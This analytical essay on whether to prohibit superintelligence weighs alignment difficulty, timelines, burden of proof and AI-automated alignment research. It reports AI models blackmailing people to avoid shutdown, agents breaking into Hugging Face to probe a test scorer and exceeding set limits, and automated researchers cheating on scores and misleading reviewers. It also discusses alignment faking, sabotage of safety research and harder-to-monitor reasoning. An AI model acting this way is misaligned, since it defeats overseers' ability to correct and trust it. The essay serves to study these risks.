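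Ord thinks the best short answer to when AI will arrive is "We don't know". A minister might take this as permission to pick the most convenient date. Ord compares the minister to the mayor of a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

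His own plan includes a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers that word to "pause" because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. He hasn't decided exactly what the moratorium should limit. It could cap what systems can do, how much they improve each year, or how much computing power companies may use to automate AI research.

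He also thinks that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, and complains that many people call verification impossible after less than a day's thought. In one of his examples, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted proof that the other had scrapped its nuclear bombers. Someone suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where spy planes could see them. Governments might similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips, though it would be much harder to prove that a better training algorithm had been destroyed.

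Ord's hope for an agreement depends partly on AI progressing gradually. He expects that as AI approaches the dangerous level, leaders will see the threat to their own families and countries without having to extrapolate. But Nadia's argument for a prohibition depends mostly on the possibility that AI arrives early, which would probably give leaders little time to see the threat. Ord gave his views in July, four months before METR's report on Anthropic.

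Ord would have little reason to want a moratorium this year if he learned that transformative AI was fifty years off. But even if he learned that alignment was easy, he would still object that Silicon Valley has no right to make the decision for everyone. He thinks building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. That part of his case, like the statement's demand for public support, doesn't depend on either premise.

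### Where Irving and Miotti belong

Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, explains in his October essay his estimate of a 50% chance that everyone dies. The figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to remain open until it is too late to change course. He thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and that the time to pause is now.

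Geoffrey Irving is less uncertain about timing than about difficulty. In a June interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (Reed, 2026), he expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, but allows that it could take ten to twenty. He is undecided about difficulty. The leading companies plan to train models to have good character, use AI to supervise other AI, and watch closely for deception. Irving thinks this could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

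He thinks the doubt will last because all the companies' evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways, and he expects their behaviour to shift when they surpass their supervisors. He saw a small version of this in about 2022, when his team at DeepMind had trained a model to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After they taught it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions politely but readily wrote horrible racist poems. The team could notice and correct this, so the example is better evidence that good behaviour can fail to carry over than that developers can't fix the failure.

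The counterfactual test gives a mixed result for Irving. If superintelligence were fifteen years away, which is within his range, he would probably still want to slow down, since he says governments should ideally have acted some time ago. If it were fifty years away, his new research organisation, Resolution, would have time to work on its theories, and the reason to pause this year would mostly disappear. That reason would also disappear if someone showed that the companies' plan works. He belongs in this group, though on timing he is much nearer to Christiano than Ord is.

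Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, belongs in the same group as MIRI, although one of his articles suggests that timing is his main concern. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. But he wrote in his other article that month that simply slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction. In the two-date model, a short delay does almost nothing only if alignment typically takes several decades or more.

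If Miotti learned that superintelligence was fifty years away, he would probably still want a prohibition well before then, because he warns in *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June, that better algorithms and chips may soon make monitoring impossible. If alignment turned out to be easy, however, he would lose his main premise. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) begins with the claim that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more competent than any human.

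His definition of superintelligence makes the difficulty premise almost impossible to test. He describes it as swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control". A system that people had learned to control would not count, however clever it was, so nobody could ever meet a requirement that superintelligence be controllable. A British bill that he supports avoids this problem. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced it, defines superintelligence as a system that "could disempower state authorities", according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. That definition describes what a system can do and leaves open whether anyone can make it safe.

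### Who has to prove what

The signers of the Superintelligence Statement want developers to show that superintelligence is safe, whereas people who want to stop a technology usually have to show that it is dangerous. Who has the burden of proof makes a large difference when the evidence is poor. Suppose everyone would accept at most a 5% chance of catastrophe, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 1% to 50%. Critics can't prove that the risk is above 5%, and developers can't prove that it is below. Development therefore continues if the burden of proof is on the critics and stops if it is on the developers.

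Ord argues that people who impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence first. Developers also know the most about their systems and stand to profit from them, and wrongly delaying a technology is usually reversible, unlike extinction. Medicine already works roughly this way, since drug companies have to show regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wants governments to license AI on similar terms. Companies would have to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before developing it and again before releasing it.

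Most governments let a drug company make a compound and test it on volunteers while it gathers evidence, so requiring a guarantee before development is stricter. The policy analyst Dean Ball asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. Marketing AI Institute reports his argument that a ban with a safety condition would require an official institution for developing superintelligence. Governments, which already have armies and police, would then have sole control of it, and Ball considers that the worst possible way to build it.

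People have occasionally shown that something was safe before they tried it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations persuaded them that it wouldn't. They understood the physics well enough to do this, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The tools for examining models don't make up for this lack. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, who works on such tools at Google DeepMind, as saying that the tools can demonstrate misalignment but that failing to find any "tells us little".

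A company might therefore solve alignment and be unable to prove it. Nadia would keep the prohibition until researchers could demonstrate safety, which may take considerably longer than achieving it. Putting the burden of proof on developers means she doesn't have to estimate how difficult alignment is before the prohibition begins, but the difficulty still determines when it can end.

Ball's worry about governments is harder to answer. A licensing authority doesn't have to build anything itself, just as drug regulators don't manufacture pills. But the first licence would let a company operate a system more powerful than any army, and few governments would leave that to a private company.

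### If scientists never agree

Irving's essay also creates a problem for the Superintelligence Statement. If the basic disagreements will stay open until superintelligence exists, a prohibition gives scientists more time to argue but may not give them the evidence to settle anything. They already disagree widely. Henry cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Critics said the questions encouraged alarm, but the field was split even if they were right.

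A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so every government should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. This shared interest would help to start a prohibition, but only if governments already believe that nobody could control superintelligence. A president who expects his own country to control it has an interest in building it first. Aguirre notes that in September Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

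The prohibition could also outlast a complete solution to alignment if the public remains too wary to approve superintelligence. In the organisers' polling, which Zvi cites in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Once alignment was solved, someone who supports a halt only because of misalignment should want to drop the requirement for public approval, while Ord would keep it.

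The signers can reply that the prohibition should never end if nobody ever shows that superintelligence is safe. This reply is consistent, but it commits them to something close to a permanent ban if Yampolskiy is right that people could never control such a system. Many of them may not have realised this when they signed.

### Whether the argument forbids too much

If an unproven chance of disaster were enough to justify a prohibition, governments could ban almost any new technology, and could have banned computer research in 1965. Nadia has to answer that this case is different because the chance is 8%, or about one in twelve, and the harm would be irreversible and fall on everyone.

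Ord makes the case at even lower odds. A 1% chance of extinction means roughly 80 million expected deaths, about as many as in the Second World War, before counting future generations. This is a strong reason to spend far more on prevention. An argument for a ban also needs a minimum probability, because one chance in a million still gives about 8,000 expected deaths, and few people would prohibit a major technology for that. So even these advocates need rough forecasts. They don't need to predict a date, but they have to be fairly confident that the chance of an early catastrophe isn't tiny.

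The benefits a ban would give up also matter. In Nadia's example, there is a 12% chance that dangerous AI arrives within five years without causing a catastrophe, and in some of those cases it might cure many diseases. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, suggests that replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" makes the claim sound much more plausible. Advanced AI might develop a universal vaccine, deflect an asteroid or help against runaway climate change, and a ban could take away tools people need to survive.

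Asteroids are a poor example because, in *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next hundred years at about one in a million. Decades without superintelligence would therefore add almost nothing to that risk. Vaccines are a better example because he puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in thirty, but researchers may not need superintelligence to develop vaccines. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* points out that AI already helps to diagnose disease and speed up scientific discovery without outthinking humanity, and the signers' prohibition wouldn't cover such tools.

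Irving thinks people have barely begun to use the models they already have, which he calls a "product overhang". He expects that if all new training stopped, people would still be finding better uses for existing models ten years later. He admits that a pause would mean going without stronger models that could do more things better and probably more cheaply, but he would still choose it. For someone with a fatal illness that only a stronger model could cure, waiting might be the wrong choice even at Nadia's 8%.

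## Whether progress on alignment weakens the case

Nadia's 8% estimate of the risk of catastrophe would fall if researchers got closer to solving alignment. If her median estimate for the remaining work dropped from twelve years to six, the chance that five years won't be enough would fall from about 80% to 57%, and her estimate of the risk would fall to a little under 6%.

Not all progress would have this effect. If Nadia already expected researchers to get this far by now, her estimated solution date doesn't change. The progress also has to be on the work that takes longest, which in Soares's toy model is the 25-year pieces.

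Suppose that a discovery does halve everybody's estimate of the time alignment still needs, and that dangerous AI is three years away. The two-date model then gives these results:

| Median time to solve alignment | Chance of success without a halt | Halt needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, halved to 2.5 | Rises from 30% to 57% | Falls from 15 years to 6 |
| 30 years, halved to 15 | Rises from 1% to 5% | Falls from 105 years to 51 |
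| 100 years, halved to 50 | Rises from 0.02% to 0.2% | Falls from 357 years to 177 |

The discovery would most reassure people who think alignment is moderately hard, such as Amodei. It would reassure MIRI less, even though MIRI's case rests on difficulty, because MIRI expects alignment to take so much longer than the time available that halving its estimate would still leave researchers almost certain to be late. To change MIRI's demand, progress would have to show that the problem is of a different kind from the one MIRI describes.

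### What has gone well

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In early 2025 he was nervous because companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Some of the resulting models cheated on coding tests or lied, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote his colleagues a worried memo, which he now says "didn't age well". In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he says he is more optimistic about alignment than he has ever been.

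His main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one AI puts the model into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another AI judges its response. By this measure, the Claude model of September 2025 was much better aligned than those of May, and November's was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over the same months. Blackmail and similar behaviour in Anthropic's models fell to essentially zero after a colleague added training data aimed at it.

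A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Claude Opus 4.5 much better at spotting tests, and removed that data. The finished model spotted tests less often and also misbehaved less, which one wouldn't expect if it behaved well only when it recognised a test. Leike's best guess is that awareness of testing explains little of the improvement, though he can't say whether the same is true of other companies' models.

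Some researchers have gone further than Leike. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. His new estimate is still close to the one on which Nadia bases her case for a prohibition.

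Researchers have also recently tested whether AI can do some of the repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. Five copies worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy would read the literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and post the result where the other four could see it.

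A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five public tests, so a method that produced no improvement on one test scored zero, however well it did on the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The copies found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvement carried over to tests the copies had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. It mostly persisted in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault.

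For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea both reduced the fault and passed the check on general ability.

Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans had to submit an idea without trying it out, while the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best of that many attempts will usually look better than a single attempt, even if the AI is no more capable than the humans. A fairer conclusion is that AI can now search through many plausible fixes very cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

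In a smaller study, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. This setup is closer to what companies would need if each generation of AI is to help align the next, although the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 had been told to fix.

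All this should bring the solution date forward for someone who thinks most of the remaining work is finding faults and training them away. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. They also didn't test whether the fixes last through a great deal of further reinforcement learning, which companies usually use to make models more capable.

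### What has gone wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI has also found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, which matters because developers often catch misbehaviour by reading what a model writes to itself while it works. In September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests.

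Reward hacking, which means pursuing the score instead of the task, was one of the ten faults in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Half an hour of training can reduce it in a small model on a standard test. That doesn't show how a swarm of far more capable agents will behave over several days, and Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only during long pieces of work. Experiments on such failures would also take much longer, so alignment might improve more slowly than the abilities it is supposed to keep in check.

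The incidents came after the improvement that Leike describes, and OpenAI's models were among those that had improved. The incidents are compatible with that improvement. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argued in March that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a fault occurs half as often per task and companies give their agents ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many incidents, and each may do more harm because the agents can do more.

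Garriga-Alonso could reply that engineers learn from failures like these. He thinks alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". People found out about the break-in, and OpenAI could still decide not to release a model. The incidents are strong evidence that present methods don't reliably control present models, but much weaker evidence that alignment will take generations, because people could still correct the mistake.

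In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, Hubinger says he thinks present models are pretty well aligned, and that he would probably trust the ideals of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human. He worries that developers haven't yet faced the problems that are expected to make alignment hard, so his argument doesn't depend on incidents.

One of those reasons is the difficulty of overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. At present, a person can check what a model has done by reading the record. Long records are tedious to read, even if other models can help, but people can understand everything in them. Once they no longer can, developers will lose a reliable way to tell whether a fix has worked. Leike calls the present situation "easy mode" because people can still check what models do, and he admits that his team spent much of 2025 working on tasks with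 no clear right answer and didn't make much progress.

The other reason concerns why a model behaves well. Hubinger had given a talk at the start of 2024 about three ways in which training might produce a model with bad goals, and he later went back to see how they had fared:

- Learning to predict human text might by itself produce a misaligned model. He had put the chance of a catastrophic problem at 5–10%, and lowered it to 1–5% because models had grown much larger without this happening.
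- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character that the model had picked up from its reading. He had put this at 10–15%. It has happened, but so far the characters have been easy to catch, since they tend to write down their bad intentions.
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, might reward a model for gathering money and influence. He had put this at 20–25% and still considers it the most worrying. Developers had done little of this training when he wrote.

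The third possibility is the worst because such a model would have a reason to fake good behaviour in training. If it succeeded, its goals would no longer affect its score, so training would stop correcting them. Hubinger would therefore expect good results on today's models whether alignment turns out to be moderately hard or very hard.

### What alignment researchers expect

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers from the spring of 2024. Most did not agree that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI, and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI. Most respondents also didn't expect AGI within five years, so their pessimism can't have come only from a belief that AGI was about to arrive.

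The respondents were young, and most had answered an appeal on LessWrong, where worry about alignment is common. The survey also predates the improvements of 2025 and the incidents of 2026, and it's hard to say which would have changed the answers more.

Two surveys from 2026 give some idea of how opinion has changed, although neither repeated the question. In February, 59 people who were about to attend a private summit on existential risk gave a median 25% chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median date for AGI was 2033. They leaned very slightly towards spending less effort on AI takeover than the field does now, and those who expected AGI later leaned that way most. In their essays for the summit, they disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some treated AI-led alignment research as a workable strategy, while others doubted that it amounted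 to more than building superintelligence and hoping for the best.

The other survey is by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a small research group. In it, 84% of voters on a public forum thought deceptive AI could hide from the tools researchers use to look inside models. A panel of 14 researchers was much more evenly divided, but many of them specialise in animal welfare or in preventing extreme suffering. The poll reflects confidence in one kind of tool and is very little evidence of whether alignment will be solved first.

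None of these groups is neutral. People who think alignment is easy seldom go into alignment research, and Garriga-Alonso, who came to think so, left. The surveys are good evidence that others agree with MIRI that the field is behind schedule, but they don't show that many researchers share its view of how far behind.

### Whether success on present models counts

MIRI gives successes like Leike's little weight. It says that training changes a model's surface behaviour without giving it the goals behind that behaviour, just as a tiger can learn that eating its trainer brings the whip without coming to share the trainer's wish to stay alive. MIRI argues that harder tests wouldn't help much either. Giving someone power in a board game while they know they are being watched doesn't show whether they would abuse great power, and on the first critical try the AI would have real power.

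MIRI treats failures differently. It cites Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2023 for hostile conversations, as a glimpse of what lies behind a model's polished behaviour. It also cites a January 2024 experiment in which a model kept secret instructions from its evaluators and tried, incompetently, to work out when to lie to them. But if the good behaviour of weak models is not evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, it might seem that their bad behaviour isn't either.

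There is some justification for giving alignment failures more weight than successes. Developers who can't control models weaker than themselves have little hope of controlling stronger ones, while developers who can control weaker models may still fail with stronger ones.

As an illustration, suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. They give a new model a 10% chance of a serious failure in its first year if alignment is hard, and a 5% chance if it is easy. A serious failure then raises the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 67%, while a clean first year lowers it only to 49%. Clean years still add up, and if they are independent, about thirteen of them offset one failure.

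So it is consistent to give failures far more weight than successes, but not to ignore successes. Anyone who counts Sydney as evidence that alignment is hard has to count each later model that didn't behave like Sydney as slight evidence that it isn't. The successes probably aren't independent, since companies train their models in similar ways and one hidden flaw could run through all of them, so thirteen successes are too few. Optimists likewise can't count better audit scores as progress and then blame the Hugging Face break-in on a badly built test.

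It would help if each side said in advance what results it would accept as evidence. Hubinger, at least, has lowered his estimate for one of his three dangers in response to contrary evidence. Next, he wants researchers to deliberately build models with the hard kind of misalignment, which comes from training on long tasks, and learn to fix them. He also wants them to get good at predicting how a model will turn out from the way they plan to train it.

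Together, his suggestions would make a good test. One team produces a model that hides its bad goals. A second team, which hasn't seen the model, designs a method for training such goals away and gets one attempt to use it. The first team, which knows what goals it gave the model, then checks whether the method worked. If the second team succeeded repeatedly on models more capable than those it had practised on, the claim that nobody can get alignment right on the first try would look much weaker.

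MIRI could still object that none of these models had a real chance to seize power, and no experiment that people could survive would answer that objection. Amodei or Christiano, however, could change their minds because of the experiments alone, since both already expect people to learn a lot about stronger systems from weaker ones.

### When AI does the research

Another way to solve alignment sooner is to have AI do most of the work. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence in four years. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after several resignations, but Leike is still pursuing the idea at Anthropic.

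He argues that it makes the job much easier. People need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it, instead of having to align a superintelligence themselves. They can understand the model's work because it is in their own field. If humans could eventually find out how to align superintelligence, an equally capable model could too.

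"Eventually" is a problem if some of the work takes 25 years. Suppose that dangerous AI arrives in ten years and that AI can help with the slow pieces only in the last two. People do eight years' worth in the first eight years, so the AI has to get through the other seventeen in two. It must speed up the serial work 8.5-fold, since 8 + 2 × 8.5 = 25. In general, if dangerous AI arrives in A years and the help lasts for the final h of them, the necessary speedup is

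1 + (25 − A) / h.

| Dangerous AI arrives in | Help in the last year only | Help in the last 2 years | Help in the last 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 21-fold | 11-fold | 5-fold |
| 10 years | 16-fold | 8.5-fold | 4-fold |
| 20 years | 6-fold | 3.5-fold | 2-fold |

Measured speedups are still far from 8.5. Around November 2025, the managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said in an informal poll that they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If that was the most they would have given up, the tools were making their teams about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. METR later estimated a higher speedup of 1.9 times, but that was for Anthropic's progress in making models more capable. Both figures also describe whole teams, which are easier to speed up than a single long piece of thinking.

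The work that people must still do at their own pace limits how much AI can speed up research overall. Leike's team now has Claude write almost all of its research code and read most of its transcripts, and he says that decisions needing good judgement take up only a very small fraction of the team's time. Suppose such decisions make up 10% of the slow work and AI can't speed them up. Everything else must then go about 51 times as fast to reach an 8.5-fold speedup overall. If they make up 12%, the overall speedup can't reach 8.5-fold, however fast everything else goes.

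Running more copies of the AI doesn't solve this. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams doing the same work produce hardly more than one. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work among them, prevent duplication and combine the results. Many experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes just as long.

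Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share everything they find. But copies of one model have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues contains hints of both effects. When they stopped the five copies from reading one another's results on flattery, the copies achieved 17% of the possible improvement instead of 23%, though this was tried only once. The copies also proposed similar methods. On flattery, 98% of the proposals were versions of the same approach, and on power seeking the figure was 95%. This similarity did no visible harm when the literature already contained a good approach. It would be more worrying on a problem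 where the field's first idea is wrong, which is the kind of problem Soares thinks takes 25 years.

Trammell writes about research in general, so his argument also applies to making AI more capable. If that work runs into limits too, dangerous systems will arrive later than in forecasts based on millions of automated researchers. He says nobody knows yet how tight the limits are.

AI labour therefore also makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, which can cancel out the help it gives alignment research. Suppose dangerous AI would be two years away without AI help, and the help speeds up both capabilities and alignment research fivefold. Dangerous AI then arrives in about five months, and alignment researchers do two years' worth of work in that time, the same amount as they would have done without the help. If AI speeds up capabilities research fivefold but alignment research only threefold, they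 do only 1.2 years' worth. Christiano and Amodei have good reason to fear this imbalance, because it is easier for an AI to tell whether it has made a model more capable than whether it has made it safer.

A halt would break the link between the two. In the earlier example, dangerous AI arrives in ten years. If AI only triples the speed of the slow work in the last two years, researchers will have done 14 of the 25 years' worth by year ten. If governments halt the development of more capable models just before dangerous AI arrives, but let researchers keep using existing ones, the remaining 11 years' worth will take three years and eight months. Without AI help, the halt would have to last 15 years, so in this example AI makes the halt much shorter but still necessary.

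### Whether anyone could trust the results

All of this assumes that the AI systems doing the research work honestly and competently. MIRI says that plans to align superintelligence using unaligned AI are unsound, and it has published a paper on the hazards of giving such systems work as complex as alignment research. The plan looks circular because developers would need an aligned AI to find out how to align AI.

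Leike answers that a system with human-level ability is far easier to align than a superintelligence, so researchers can solve the easier problem first. Hubinger, who also supports the plan, says the hard problems might appear before the models are good enough to solve them, and people would then have to do much of the work themselves. He adds that researchers who have never worked on the hard problems won't be able to tell whether the AI is solving them well. And if companies are racing, the AI may not have time to finish.

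One commenter on Leike's post thinks the greater danger is honest error. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If a field consists mostly of copies of one model, they will tend to make the same mistakes and miss them when checking each other's work. Every part of research also involves judgement, even choosing which results to plot, so people can't pick out the doubtful decisions and check only those. Leike suggests having models repeat the most interesting results many times. That would catch chance errors, but a copy with the same blind spot as the original will probably get the same wrong answer.

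Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 methods proposed by their AI researchers, which were copies of Opus 4.8, and found cheating in 39. Usually the AI researcher had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that random variation would raise its score. In eight cases it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the 39 methods was among the winners the study reports. That is fairly reassuring, but the reviewer and the judge that confirmed each case of cheating were also copies of Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues say that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one with a stronger desire for reward might tamper with the scores.

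In the discussion of his post, Hubinger said that sabotage of safety research worries him most. A misaligned model wouldn't need to be able to overpower anyone itself. If developers let it help design its successor, it could try to pass on its own goals and leave that to the successor. Reversing the sign of a few experimental results might be enough, and a model could do that without much visible planning. Hubinger wants developers to build safeguards that make such sabotage difficult, so that they can get useful work even from a model they can't fully trust. These safeguards should work for a time, though probably not against models much cleverer than their designers.

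The optimist Hubinger was answering argues that today's models are well aligned and that each can supervise a slightly smarter successor, so people never face a big jump in ability. This is the best argument for the plan, but it requires every handover to go right. If each handover has a 99% chance of going right, ten in a row succeed about 90% of the time. At 97%, they succeed about 74% of the time. Hubinger expects handovers to become less reliable because he thinks the gap in ability between successive models is growing. Another participant replied that the gap looks constant on most benchmarks, which would leave the chance of failure at each step roughly where it is now.

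The forum writer who doubted that people would solve even a problem as easy as the steam engine also objects to relying on AI to solve alignment. The writer argues that nobody knows how hard alignment is, nobody has tried this approach, and everyone dies if it fails. The writer also argues that the more of the work people hand over to AI, the less able they are to tell whether it is going well. Even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, the writer puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10%.

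A long international halt is also a plan of unknown difficulty that nobody has tried. Governments might fail to agree, or agree and then cheat. If a treaty collapses after five years, people can still try something else, though they have lost some of the benefits of AI and perhaps some goodwill. They may not have that chance if an AI that everyone trusted has been wrong about alignment for five years, because they may find out only when they switch on the system it helped to design.
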